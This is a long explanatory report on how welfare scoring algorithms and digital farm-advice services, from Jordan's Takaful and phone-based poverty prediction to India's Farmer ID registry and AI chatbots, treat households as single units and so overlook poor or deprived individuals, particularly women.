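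No trial that randomly varies which spouse receives an AI system's advice appears to have reported results. Two large registered trials of farm chatbots assign whole villages at random. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 Kenyan villages, and *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages with more than 2,600 farming households. Comparing villages with and without the chatbot can show whether access helps farmers, but not whether a family does better when the husband, the wife or both can use it. To learn that, researchers would have to give separate access to randomly chosen spouses, as the Ugandan team did with its video, and ask both spouses what changed.

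## Welfare algorithms that score households

Welfare agencies have for years used formulas that give each household a single score, which they use to decide who gets cash. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) reports that the number of countries with social registries, which supply the data for many of these formulas, rose from 23 in 2013 to 60 in 2022.

### How a proxy means test works

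In countries where most people work informally, officials have few payslips or tax records to check. Measuring a family's consumption takes a long interview, which costs too much to repeat for everyone who applies for aid. A proxy means test instead estimates consumption from things officials can observe more easily, such as the family's housing, assets and size.

A survey team first measures what a sample of households consume and divides each household's total by its number of members. An analyst then fits an equation such as

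ln C = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + ε,

where C is consumption per person and each x is a visible trait, such as the roof material or the number of children. The analyst chooses a and the weights b to bring the predictions as close as possible to the measured consumption, and ε is the part that the traits do not predict. If a metal roof has a weight of 0.2, the equation predicts about 22 per cent more consumption for a household with one than for an otherwise identical household without.

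Officials then collect the same traits from everyone who applies, put them into the equation and rank the households by predicted consumption. They pay the poorest first, until they reach a cut-off or run out of money. Some newer versions use machine learning instead of the equation, but usually still predict the household's consumption per person.

### Poor people above the cut-off

The method gives every member of a household the same score. The table below uses invented figures to show what each member of two families of four consumes in a month. A person counts as poor if they consume less than 100, and the agency pays households whose members consume less than 100 on average.

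| Member | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 150 | 130 |
| Wife | 90 | 80 |
| Son | 120 | 80 |
| Daughter | 80 | 70 |
| Average per person | 110 | 90 |

Even if the formula predicted both averages exactly, the agency would pay Household B and reject Household A, where the wife and daughter are poor.

Analysts usually judge such a formula by two error rates, which Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, define as follows:

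exclusion error = poor households rejected ÷ all poor households

inclusion error = non-poor households accepted ÷ all accepted households.

In this example, both errors are zero when measured by household. But the agency misses two of the five poor people, so the exclusion error measured by person is 40 per cent. One of the four people in the household it pays is not poor, so the inclusion error measured by person is 25 per cent.

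If the husband in Household A took another 30 from his daughter, the household's average would still be 110 and both household error rates would still be zero. Testing an algorithm against household consumption therefore cannot detect errors within households, however large the sample, because finding them requires measuring each person's consumption.

### How many deprived people live outside poor households

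Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017), in *Are Poor Individuals Mainly Found in Poor Households?*, looked for such people in 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Standard surveys do not measure what each person consumes, so Brown and colleagues used nutrition, which many surveys record for individuals. They had body measurements for 390,000 women and children. A woman counted as underweight if her body mass index was below 18.5. A child under five counted as undernourished if much too short for their age (stunted) or much too thin for their height (wasted). Brown and colleagues then ranked each country's households by an index of assets and living conditions.

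About three-quarters of the underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households, and about half lived outside the poorest two-fifths. The results were similar in the few countries where Brown and colleagues could rank households by consumption per person.

They also tried better formulas for finding these people. The table shows what percentage of underweight women each ranking placed in the poorest groups, averaged across countries. The second and third formulas predict women's nutrition directly, while an ordinary proxy means test predicts household consumption.

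| Ranking based on | Poorest 20% | Poorest 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The household's wealth index | 25 | 48 |
| Wealth and other household traits | 32 | 56 |
| Household traits plus the woman's age, schooling and marital status | 37 | 61 |

The wealth index did only slightly better than chance, since a lottery that chose a fifth of households would reach about 20 per cent of underweight women. Adding facts about the woman herself helped, but the best formula still left 63 per cent of underweight women outside the poorest fifth.

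The result for children is partly due to how common stunting was. About a third of the children were stunted, so even if every child in the poorest fifth of households were stunted, that fifth would contain only about 60 per cent of all stunted children (assuming rich and poor households have equal numbers of children). The actual figure was 29 per cent. This limit rarely applies to the women, since only 11 per cent of them were underweight.

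Unequal sharing within families also explains only part of why many undernourished people live outside poor households. For countries where men had been measured too, Brown and colleagues ran a simulation that gave every adult in a household the household's average body mass index, and they averaged the children's measurements in the same way. If unequal sharing were the main cause, most undernourished people should then have been in poor households. The share who were rose in almost all cases, but only modestly.

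Brown and colleagues think shared health risks are another cause. Diarrhoea and fever were common among children at all levels of wealth, and illness can stop a child from absorbing the food the family provides. The three-quarters figure therefore shows that household wealth is a poor guide to who is undernourished, but it does not measure how many people get too little food because their relatives take more.

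Brown and colleagues cite an estimate from Senegal that is closer to the situation in the invented table. De Vreyer and Lambert used a survey that measured consumption at an unusually individual level, and estimated that about one in eight poor people lived in households that were not poor. An agency would miss these people even if its household formula were perfect. The estimate is far lower than three-quarters, partly because it is based on consumption rather than nutrition and defines a poor household differently.

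### Inequality in earnings

In *What is the Contribution of Intra-household Inequality to Overall Income Inequality?*, Malghan and Swaminathan (2016) analysed the earnings of more than two million couples in 37 countries between 1973 and 2013 and found that at least 30 per cent of earnings inequality lay within couples.

They used the Theil index, a measure of inequality that splits exactly into two parts:

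T = Σ sⱼ ln(mⱼ/m) + Σ sⱼTⱼ.

Here sⱼ is couple j's share of total earnings, mⱼ is the couple's average earnings per partner, and m is the average for everyone in the data. The first sum is the inequality that would remain if every couple split their earnings equally. In the second sum, Tⱼ is the inequality between the two partners, which is zero if they earn the same and about 0.69 if only one of them earns anything.

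Suppose two couples each earn a total of 100. In one couple both partners earn 50, and in the other the husband earns all 100. Inequality between the households is zero because their totals are the same, so all the inequality is within households.

The husband who earns 100 may share it equally with his wife, but the index counts her as having nothing because it measures who earned the money, not who spent it. Malghan and Swaminathan acknowledge that poverty among individuals is hard to judge without detailed data on what each person consumes. Their 30 per cent figure shows how unequal earnings are within couples, but a welfare agency should not read it as the share of poverty that household records miss.

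*Global Trends in Intra-household Gender Inequality* (Malghan and Swaminathan, 2021), a later study of 45 countries, found that earnings inequality within couples fell by about 20 per cent between 1973 and 2016.

### Estimating each member's share

A resource share is the fraction of a household's consumption that goes to one member. In Household A the wife's share is 90 out of 440, or about 20 per cent. Surveys rarely record who consumed what, so economists infer resource shares from a model. Lise and Seitz (2011), whose study Malghan and Swaminathan summarise, used the collective model to infer shares in Britain from 1968 to 2001.

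An economist can infer how a couple divides its money from something that only one partner consumes. Free time is a useful example because surveys record how many hours each partner works. In a simplified case, a woman living alone gives up 40 in wages to work fewer hours when her income from other sources rises by 100. A married woman with the same wage and tastes gives up 16 when the couple's income rises by 100. Since 16 is 40 per cent of 40, she behaves as if 40 of the extra 100 had gone to her. By comparing many couples, the economist can estimate how the division changes with each partner's wage and the couple's other income.

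An economist can infer from working hours how the division changes, but not where it started. Finding the starting point requires a further assumption, such as that marriage does not change a person's taste for free time. Apps and Rees objected to similar studies that counting housework as leisure makes a wife who does a lot of it seem better off than she is, and that objection applies here too.

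Lise and Seitz found that analysts who assume equal sharing within households could have understated inequality in individual consumption by as much as 50 per cent in the early years. The figure had fallen to 25 per cent by 2000, as people increasingly married partners with similar earnings.

An agency could use estimates like these to adjust its scores, for instance by assuming that a wife typically receives 40 per cent of a couple's consumption. This would correct the average error, but it would treat all wives in similar households alike, whether their husbands share equally or give them almost nothing.

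### Jordan's Takaful programme

Takaful, a cash programme that the Jordanian government launched in 2019 with World Bank support, shows how these choices work in practice. Human Rights Watch investigated it through documents, correspondence with officials and 70 interviews, including 36 with individuals or families who had applied.

The head of the household fills in the application. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, takes about 80 per cent of the data from a national registry that connects 37 government agencies. The Fund first checks that the applicant is a Jordanian citizen, that the head does not work for the public sector or the military, and that the household is below the official poverty line. Owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) disqualifies the whole household.

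A formula then ranks the remaining households using 57 indicators of income and wealth, including housing, illness, livestock, and water and electricity use. If the applicant reports a higher income than the formula estimates, the fund uses the reported figure. It pays the poorest households first. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

Some of the rules depend on the sex or nationality of particular family members. A household headed by a woman ranks as poorer than an otherwise identical one headed by a man. This rule accounts for women in Jordan having fewer jobs and lower pay, but it does not help a wife with no income whose husband is the head. The law makes the husband or father the head by default, and a woman can take the role only in certain cases, such as when she is divorced, widowed or married to a foreigner.

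Takaful pays the head of the household, so many women can receive the money only through a husband or father. Human Rights Watch argues that this makes them more dependent on male relatives. However, its interviews could not measure how couples divided the payments, and trials of paying one spouse had mixed results.

The treatment of Jordanian women with foreign husbands is better documented. The fund confirmed that it counts only the Jordanian members of a household. Jordanian women, unlike men, generally cannot pass their citizenship to their spouses and children, so the formula treats most of these women's families as one-person households. If such a family qualifies, it receives the minimum of 40 dinars ($56) a month, while larger families can receive up to 136 dinars ($192).

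If a Jordanian woman, her Syrian husband and their three children live on 300 dinars a month, they have 60 dinars each. If the fund counts only the woman, the same 300 dinars appears to support one person. The fund does not publish its weights, so outsiders cannot calculate how much this lowers the family's priority. Human Rights Watch interviewed a woman it calls Hiba, who has such a family. She had received two emergency payments of 136 dinars under an earlier phase that accepted families like hers, but she could not get the later payments.

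A record can also leave out relatives who share meals. A factory worker named Aseel became a household of one in the registry after her divorce, although her brothers and sisters still ate at her home. Human Rights Watch did not choose a representative sample, so its interviews show how the rules affect particular families but not how many families are affected.

### The replies, and what has changed

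The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that Takaful was "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty reduction programs" in Jordan and was part of a wider effort to extend social protection to everyone. The National Aid Fund said that its indicators capture several dimensions of poverty, and that only a newer car or a larger business excludes a family by itself. About a quarter of the families it paid owned a car. The fund acknowledged that its programmes serve only Jordanian households, but pointed out that an Islamic charity fund helps families regardless of nationality. Human Rights Watch replied that the charity fund covers few families and usually pays little.

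The government's description of the formula cites a World Bank simulation on survey data, which found that the formula "approximates well the poverty level of households". This is a fair test of whether Takaful ranks households correctly. But for the reason the invented table illustrates, it could not detect a poor wife in a household correctly ranked as less poor.

The programme has grown since 2023. *250,000 Jordanian Families Receive Monthly Aid from the National Aid Fund* (Khaberni, 2026), an Arabic news report from November 2026, quotes the fund's director as saying that its monthly programmes reach nearly 1.2 million people. Janz and Nimeh (2025) found that the cash programme raised children's school enrolment but had limited success in raising household income and assets.

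The government also plans to use household rankings for more services. In 2024 it approved a plan to extend the registry to five more, including health insurance and energy support, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). A newer programme aims to insure 150,000 people through an "upgraded national welfare formula", according to a World Bank (2025) fact sheet. If these services count family members as Takaful did in 2023, a family could lose both its cash aid and its insurance through the same mistake. A new social registry was due by the end of 2025, but Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (2026) gave June 2026 as the revised date.

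Some support now goes to individual family members. *2026 Instructions Expand Economic and Social Empowerment for Aid Families* (the newspaper Al-Ghad, 2026, also in Arabic) reports that rules published in August 2026 open training, job placement and business support to different members of families on monthly aid. But one member's new job can still change what the whole family receives. In October, *2,778 families exit National Aid support after members secure jobs, Ministry says* (Ammon News, 2026) reported on families that had left the programme after members found lasting work. If a grown son gets the job but doesn't share his wages, his mother may be worse off than before.

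### Predicting poverty from phone records

Another approach predicts poverty from how people use their phones instead of from a questionnaire. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested this with data from an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan. The records date from late 2015 and early 2016, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but its design shows how a phone can stand in for a household.

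The programme worked in some of the poorest villages in Balkh province. It counted a household as ultra-poor if its village ranked it among the poorest and it met at least three of six criteria, such as having no productive assets or no adult man with an income. Aiken and colleagues asked families for permission to use their phone records and matched 535 households to data from one mobile operator.

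The researchers chose one phone to represent each household. In the 65 households with several phones and a designated head, they used the head's phone. In 17 others, the head had no phone but someone else did, so they picked one of the household's phones at random. From the records, they calculated 797 measures of phone use, such as average call length, the number of cell towers the phone connected to, and how often the person bought credit. They trained a model to predict from these measures whether a household was ultra-poor, and tested it on households they had left out of training.

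The researchers measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen household that is not ultra-poor. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Recall is the percentage of ultra-poor households that each method would have selected if the programme could accept 27 per cent of the sample, the share that was ultra-poor.

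| Data | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 0.68 | 42% |
| Consumption survey | 0.71 | 45% |
| Asset survey | 0.73 | 49% |

Combining all three sources raised the AUC to 0.78. Phone records were nearly as good as a survey at reproducing the programme's decisions. Since those decisions applied to whole households, the test could not show whether a wife with no phone was poorer than her husband.

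The study combined data from three different units. The phone usually belonged to a male head, the household's main woman answered the questions about consumption and assets, and the ultra-poor label applied to the whole household. When Aiken and colleagues used the head's phone to predict the consumption or assets that the woman reported, the model did poorly. Earlier work in Rwanda predicted phone owners' own wealth much more accurately. Aiken and colleagues suspect the results differed mainly because nearly everyone in the Afghan villages was poor, but they also note the change from individuals to households. The study cannot separate the two explanations. Using all of a household's phones instead of the head's made the main predictions slightly less accurate.

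People without phones leave no call records. In the full survey, 72 per cent of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88 per cent of other households. In a simulation that included households without phones, the method worked about as well as before if the programme accepted those households first. If the programme put them last, the method did little better than a lottery. Accepting them first would help only when nobody in the household had a phone, so a woman without a phone would still depend on her husband's call records if he had one.

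Togo then used methods based on the Afghan work to distribute emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. Aiken and colleagues list Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Pakistan among the other countries that used phone data to guide transfers.

More recently, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray improved predictions from Indonesian household surveys with about 1.5 million entries. They grouped neighbouring districts with similar spending, trained a separate model for each group, and added information about nearby areas. Exclusion errors fell from 28 per cent with standard machine learning to 20 per cent.

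That is a large improvement for poor households that the older model would have rejected. But the new model was still tested on whether it could identify households whose spending per person fell in the bottom 40 per cent. Facts about the district are also the same for everyone in a household, so they cannot help a model tell a poor wife from a husband who is not poor.

### The case for scoring households

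Brown and colleagues criticize targeting households but give three reasons why policymakers prefer it. Standard surveys do not measure individual consumption. Finding particular members who need help could be expensive, and officials who tried to help them might seem intrusive or paternalistic. Poorer households are more likely to contain deprived people, because a household's total resources limit what anyone in it can have.

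Aiken and colleagues estimate that a proxy means test costs about $4 per household and a community ranking about $2.20, while phone records cost almost nothing once an agency has access to them. For the roughly 126,000 households that the Afghan programme screened, a proxy means test would have cost about $503,000, or 4 per cent of the budget. Measuring what each member eats and spends would take far longer than recording the family's roof and livestock, as a proxy means test does.

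Household scores can also do much better than no targeting. If a programme had places for 27 per cent of the Afghan sample, a lottery would reach 27 per cent of ultra-poor households on average, while scores based on phone records would reach 42 per cent and scores based on the asset survey would reach 49 per cent. For the same total payments, the scores would give ultra-poor households as a group about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as a lottery or equal payments to everyone would, although more than half of these households would still get nothing.

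The gain is smaller when the aim is to reach undernourished individuals. The poorest fifth of African households contained a quarter of underweight women, about 1.25 times as many as a random fifth would. Adding facts about the woman herself to Brown and colleagues' best formula raised the share reached only from 32 to 37 per cent.

Household data is clearly good enough for some purposes. Malghan and Swaminathan found that countries with high earnings inequality among couples also had high inequality among individuals, so comparisons between countries would hardly change if they used individual earnings instead. Haddad and Kanbur's 1990 study of nutrition in the Philippines, which Malghan and Swaminathan describe in their earlier paper, found that ignoring differences within households distorted the levels of poverty and inequality by at least 30 per cent but barely changed which groups within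 the country were worst off. A ministry deciding which province needs more money can therefore rely on household data more safely than one deciding whether a particular woman is poor.

Speed is another advantage. According to Human Rights Watch, at the start of the pandemic Jordan paid three months of emergency cash to 237,000 households that relied on informal work. An agency that first had to interview every adult could not have acted as quickly.

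These arguments justify using a household score to decide which families get help when money is short, but they don't justify leaving a woman's foreign husband and children out of the count or paying everything to the head of the household. An agency could change both rules without changing the formula, although counting more people would either raise its costs or push other families below the cut-off.

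Human Rights Watch would replace the ranking with benefits for everyone in certain groups, such as children, old people and people with disabilities. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Development Pathways that a modest package of such benefits would cost Jordan less than 1 per cent of national income in its first year and slightly over 2 per cent by 2035. Brown and colleagues similarly recommend near-universal programmes, such as school meals, where undernutrition is widespread. These programmes spend some of their money on people who are not poor, but they can be run without data on how a family divides its income. A school meal would reach the daughter in Household A even though her family is above the cut-off.

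## Farm advice sent to the registered farmer or the phone

While a cash programme needs a household to pay, a farm-advice service needs a name and a phone number, and it often takes both from a list that officials compiled for another purpose, such as recording land or paying subsidies. India has published enough about its lists, messages and follow-up surveys to trace advice from the database to the field.

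### A register of landholders

AgriStack is a set of databases that India's state governments maintain under a national programme. One lists farmers, another maps the land in each village, and a third records what grows on each plot every season. Each farmer on the list gets a Farmer ID that links to their land, livestock, crops and benefits. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives* (2026) calls AgriStack "a single source of truth" about farmers, land and crops. The ID also connects farmers to income support, crop insurance, credit, sales at guaranteed prices and disaster relief, so a farmer without one can miss out on these as well as on advice.

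The names come mainly from land records. In Maharashtra, according to the ministry's *Digital Identities to Farmers* (2026), the state's database of land rights feeds directly into the farmer registry, so the registry is only as accurate as the land records. The registry covers farmers who hold land, including women. The software can also enrol tenants, but each state decides whether to include them. The wife on the invented farm doesn't own or rent the maize plot, so she fits neither group.

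Ramachandran (2026), in *Digitisation rush*, describes other ways the records fail to match who owns or farms the land. Heirs take over land without updating the record, tenants rent by word of mouth, and women farm plots that are in someone else's name. Ramachandran argues that who owns a plot, who farms it this season and who qualifies for a benefit are separate questions. According to ThePrint, the agriculture minister told parliament in February 2026 that each ID also records the farmer's family members. That could link the wife to the farm, but it would not show which family member manages the maize.

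### What women's share of the IDs shows

By 27 November 2025, women held 19.3 million of 76.3 million Farmer IDs, or 25 per cent, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). Ramachandran reports that the total number of IDs had grown to 110 million by October 2026.

The table compares that share with other counts. The figure for landowners comes from Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo's *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond...*, an audit of chatbot advice for Indian women who farm. IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026) covers another government advice service, and Policy Circle's *Women farmers carry Indian agriculture without equal access* covers subsidised farm credit. Women Entrepreneurs Review gives women's share of farm workers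 on e-Shram, a government register of workers. The last row is an assessment by the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, a government body, reported in Business Standard's *Women expand footprint across farming, research and agri-tech ecosystem* (2026).

| What is counted | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Landowners in rural landowning households | 14% |
| Farmers registered with Kisan Sarathi | 19% |
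| Holders of accounts with subsidised farm credit | About 22% |
| Farmer IDs | 25% |
| Farm workers on the e-Shram register | Nearly 50% |
| Activities in the crop value chain | Almost 59% |

Women do about half or more of India's farm work but hold a quarter of the farmer IDs. A land register records owners, so this gap does not by itself show who makes the farming decisions. Many farm workers, both men and women, work on other people's fields and would have no ID anyway. A woman who does most of the weeding may be following her husband's plan, and a widow who holds the title may leave the planning to her son.

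The gap also does not show that the registry leaves out women who own land. Women make up a much larger share of ID holders than of landowners, although the two figures may differ in date and coverage. But most messages that a service sends to ID holders will still go to men.

### An adviser that uses the register

The government launched Bharat-VISTAAR, an AI advice service, in February 2026. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the government's policy think-tank, describes an app, a website, a voice chatbot and a helpline that people can call without a smartphone. Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026) calls the voice assistant Bharati. The platform combines farmer records with weather forecasts, market prices and official farming guidance, and tailors its advice to details such as each farmer's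 location, crop and land records.

Land records work well for questions about the land itself, because a plot's soil, crop and chance of rain are the same whoever calls. If a woman calls about armyworm in her maize and the service finds the right plot, it doesn't matter that the record is in her husband's name. The name matters when the advice depends on the person, for example when she asks whether she can borrow against the land or claim on its insurance. It would also matter if the service could find a plot only through its owner's ID. She might then get general advice for the district while her husband got advice for the field she manages.

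### How the monsoon forecasts worked

In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent weekly AI forecasts of the monsoon by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the forecasts worked. Farmers need to know when lasting rain will begin, because seed sown after a false start may die in the dry spell that follows.

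The forecasts combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with a statistical model of past seasons. The statistical model took account of something every farmer can see, which is whether the rains have already started:

P(start next week, given no start yet) = P(start next week) ÷ P(no start yet).

In one region, the historical record alone gives a 9 per cent chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by that date, the chance is 42 per cent, which implies that they had already begun by then in nearly four-fifths of past years. In 2025, the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for almost three weeks. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the combined forecast predicted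 the pause.

The researchers could not see which farmers had irrigation, savings or hardy seed, so they gave probabilities instead of telling people when to sow. Suppose that sowing early adds G to a season's income if the rain lasts and loses L if a dry spell kills the seedlings, and that the chance of a dry spell is p. Someone who wants the highest average income should sow early if

(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + L).

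On the invented farm, sowing early might gain either spouse 30. The husband can afford to sow again, so he loses 40 if the crop fails, and he should sow early if the chance of a dry spell is below 43 per cent. The wife has no money for more seed, so she loses 90 if the crop fails, and she should sow early only if the chance is below 25 per cent. If the forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of a dry spell, he should sow his field and she should wait, so a single instruction for the whole farm would be wrong for one of them.

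Aitken and colleagues make this argument about different farms, but it also applies within a family. A probability is useful to each spouse even if the sender does not know who decides, but both need to see it. If the son tells his mother only that the rain is coming, he leaves out the probability she needs. Aitken and colleagues advise forecasters not to remove relevant information from a message, but relatives can also remove it when they pass the message on.

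### Who answered the follow-up surveys

The messages went to landholders. The recipients came from two lists, according to *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, an entry in the experiment registry of PxD, the nonprofit that helped design the messages. One list came from PM-Kisan, a national programme that gives financial support to farmers with land, and the other from a state advice service in Odisha.

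After the season began, the government's farm call centres phoned recipients in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh. According to the Press Information Bureau, between 31 and 52 per cent of the farmers surveyed had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts, mainly when they prepared land and sowed, and which crops and inputs they used. Researchers had randomly selected 4,050 farmers in Bihar and 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh from PM-Kisan's list, according to PxD's entry.

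Neither source gives the respondents' sex or position in the household. The surveys therefore show that many registered farmers, or whoever answered for them, reported a change, but not who made it. A husband who said "we sowed later" could have been speaking for the whole farm or only for his own field, and a wife who never heard the forecast would not appear in the results. This is the same proxy problem as in the household surveys, except that here a phone list determined who responded.

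The figure of 31 to 52 per cent also has no comparison group, so some farmers may have credited the forecast with a change they would have made anyway. Forecasts plausibly do change decisions, since Aitken and colleagues cite randomised experiments that found such effects, but those experiments do not confirm this range.

Two related trials had comparison groups, but neither varied which member of a household got the message. In Odisha, officials randomly chose areas where farmers would get voice calls as well as texts, and PxD compared 1,007 farmers there with 1,051 who got only texts. Harigaya's *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (2025) lists sharing messages with others among the outcomes. A forerunner to this trial, described in PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, sent forecasts to 30 per cent of farmers in some parts of Telangana and 90 per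 cent in others to study whether farmers learned about them from their peers.

Some recipients do pass the forecasts on. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh whom the University of Chicago institute interviewed, told nearby farmers about the forecast and switched to more profitable crops. His account covers his neighbours, but not who else at home had a say in the crops.

The programme has since expanded. IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) reports that AI weather advice was reaching more than 52.8 million farmers by August 2026, but that the government had not yet comprehensively assessed how its AI services affect farming.

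### Who uses AI advisers in Kenya and Bihar

With a chatbot, unlike a forecast sent by text, the user starts the conversation. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In its example, a woman in Embu County phones to ask in Swahili when to plant her beans. Software turns her speech into text and translates it into English. The system works out that the question concerns beans and depends on the weather, fetches a forecast, and finds the relevant planting guidance. A language model writes an answer, which the system translates into Swahili and reads aloud 5 to 8 seconds after she finishes speaking.

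She gets an answer without proving that she owns land, which is an advantage over a service that works from a land register. But the system has no information about whether she controls the field or the money for seed unless she mentions it.

The research firm 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers who had used the pilots, 38 per cent of them women. It measured satisfaction with a net promoter score, the percentage of people very likely to recommend a service minus the percentage unlikely to. The pilots averaged 60, compared with 26 for digital farm services in Kenya and 40 for those in Bihar, and women gave higher scores than men.

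Thirty per cent of the respondents had a degree or similar qualification, a far higher share than among small farmers in general. A third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. Half of those who had not applied the advice said they could not get the inputs or could not afford them. The survey does not distinguish between farmers whose village shop had no fertiliser and those whose husbands would not pay for it, and these problems call for different advice.

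Digital Green says FarmerChat, the app it developed from one of these pilots, now has more than a million users. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes tests of the app that run from 2025 to 2027 in India and Kenya. Researchers watch farmers use it in the field, hold workshops, and check whether the advice suits farmers' budgets and available labour. Early observations suggest that being able to speak to the app is especially important for people with little schooling, and that women benefit from a simpler start and help from their peers. Digital Green and its research partner, the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), have not yet published the full results.

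### Five years of questions to iShamba

iShamba is a Kenyan service that answers farmers' questions by text message and WhatsApp. Human experts write the answers, and the service plans to add an AI assistant. Ng'ang'a, Grossi and Wanjau (2025), in *Advancing Gender Equity in Digital Agro-Advisory Through Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, analysed text questions from women between 2020 and 2025 to find problems that the assistant might inherit. They started with 9,000 messages, which fell to 4,450 after they removed duplicates.

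About 30 per cent of the questions were in Swahili or a mix of languages, and about a quarter of all questions had no more than two words, such as "Tomato blight" or "Market price?". "Tomato blight" gives the topic but not whose tomatoes they are or what the sender can spend. iShamba's staff often wrote back to ask for more detail. An AI assistant could do the same, or it could guess the missing details.

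Staff referred about 30 per cent of the women's questions to vets, service centres or other experts. Ng'ang'a and colleagues treat this as a sign of gender bias, but they had only women's questions, so they could not tell whether staff referred men less often. Some referrals were sensible, because staff cannot examine a sick cow or test soil by text. Ng'ang'a and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that women made up only 15 per cent of iShamba's participants, which is the clearest evidence of unequal access.

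### One phone number, several people

Even that 15 per cent may not reflect who asks the questions. A service usually identifies a user by a phone number and a profile that somebody once filled in. When relatives share or borrow a phone, several people send messages under a profile that describes only one of them.

Let p be the share of numbers registered to women, a the share of questions from men's numbers that women actually ask, and b the share of questions from women's numbers that men ask. If every number sends equally many questions, women's share of all questions is

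p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose 15 per cent of a service's questions come from phones registered to women, as at iShamba. If women send 20 per cent of the questions from men's phones, and men send 20 per cent of those from women's phones, then women ask 29 per cent of all questions, almost twice the recorded share. If instead women never borrow men's phones but men send half the questions from women's phones, the true share is 7.5 per cent. The service's records would be the same in both cases. Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot about farm subsidies, had answered more than 9.3 million questions by December 2025, but that total does not show how many people asked them.

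Evidence on phone access suggests that women are more likely than men to be the ones borrowing a phone. Ng'ang'a and colleagues cite a 2023 report by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which found that women in sub-Saharan Africa were 36 per cent less likely than men to adopt mobile internet. The figure doesn't measure sharing, and some women without access will go without advice rather than borrow a phone. Counts of households with a phone, such as those in the Afghan poverty study, hide the difference between men and women, because a wife is counted as connected if her husband has a phone.

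The effect of sharing a phone depends on the message. A forecast sent weeks before the rains loses little value if the wife reads the text a few days late, but a pest warning could lose most of its value. If the son answers a voice call, no one else can listen to it later.

Repeating a message helps if the phone moves between members of the household. If the wife had an independent one-in-three chance of seeing each of four messages, she would have an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But if the son always has the phone when messages arrive and deletes them, she will not see any, however many are sent.

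Sharing a phone can also affect who gets onto the register. Farmers can sign up for a Farmer ID themselves by mobile phone, according to News On AIR's *Over 10.33 crore Farmer IDs created across country* (2026). Ramachandran warns against relying on one-time passwords, codes a system texts to a phone to confirm someone's identity. If a wife's code goes to her husband's phone, she needs his help to register or correct her record.

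### What IFPRI's audit of chatbots found

Magalhaes and colleagues tested how well five language models from 2024 serve women farmers in India: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Jamba 1.5 Large and Nova Pro 1.0. The questions covered equality between men and women, women's practical needs, and the formal and informal rules that limit them. They asked for replies suited to WhatsApp and compared their clarity, accuracy and attention to gender.

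All five models answered that being a good farmer does not depend on gender. They handled practical obstacles less well, and often stated that women "can" get land, credit or inputs without mentioning insecure land rights, limits on travel or exclusion from family decisions. GPT-4o, Claude and Nova acknowledged such barriers but tended to suggest solutions without explaining how a woman could reach them. When a question concerned informal rules, Claude misread the question and dismissed the rules as "not legal", which is little help to a woman whose family follows them.

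The replies also tended to describe women as planners and carers and men as suited to heavy work. They rarely reflected places such as parts of Bihar, where men have left to find jobs and women run the farms.

When asked how to reduce women's workload, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama mostly recommended hand tools. Magalhaes and colleagues consider these outdated and would have preferred power weeders and motorised sprayers. But a hand weeder costs little and needs no fuel, so it may be the only one of these tools that some women can buy without asking anyone. The better recommendation depends on what each woman controls. The researchers judged the replies without asking farmers.

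The audit tested only first replies, although a chatbot might do better after a follow-up question. Its questions were general and did not cover regional differences. Magalhaes and colleagues describe no matching questions from men, so the results cannot show that women got worse advice than men would have. The models are now two years old, so the results suggest faults to check for in current models but do not measure how often those faults occur in them.

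### Advice she cannot follow, and advice meant for the owner

Suppose the wife on the invented farm asks a chatbot how to grow more maize, and it suggests hybrid seed, fertiliser and a loan secured on the land. The agronomy is sound, but the advice ignores that her husband holds the title and controls the cash. The chatbot could make this mistake even if its data identified her correctly. Most of the failings in IFPRI's audit are of this kind.

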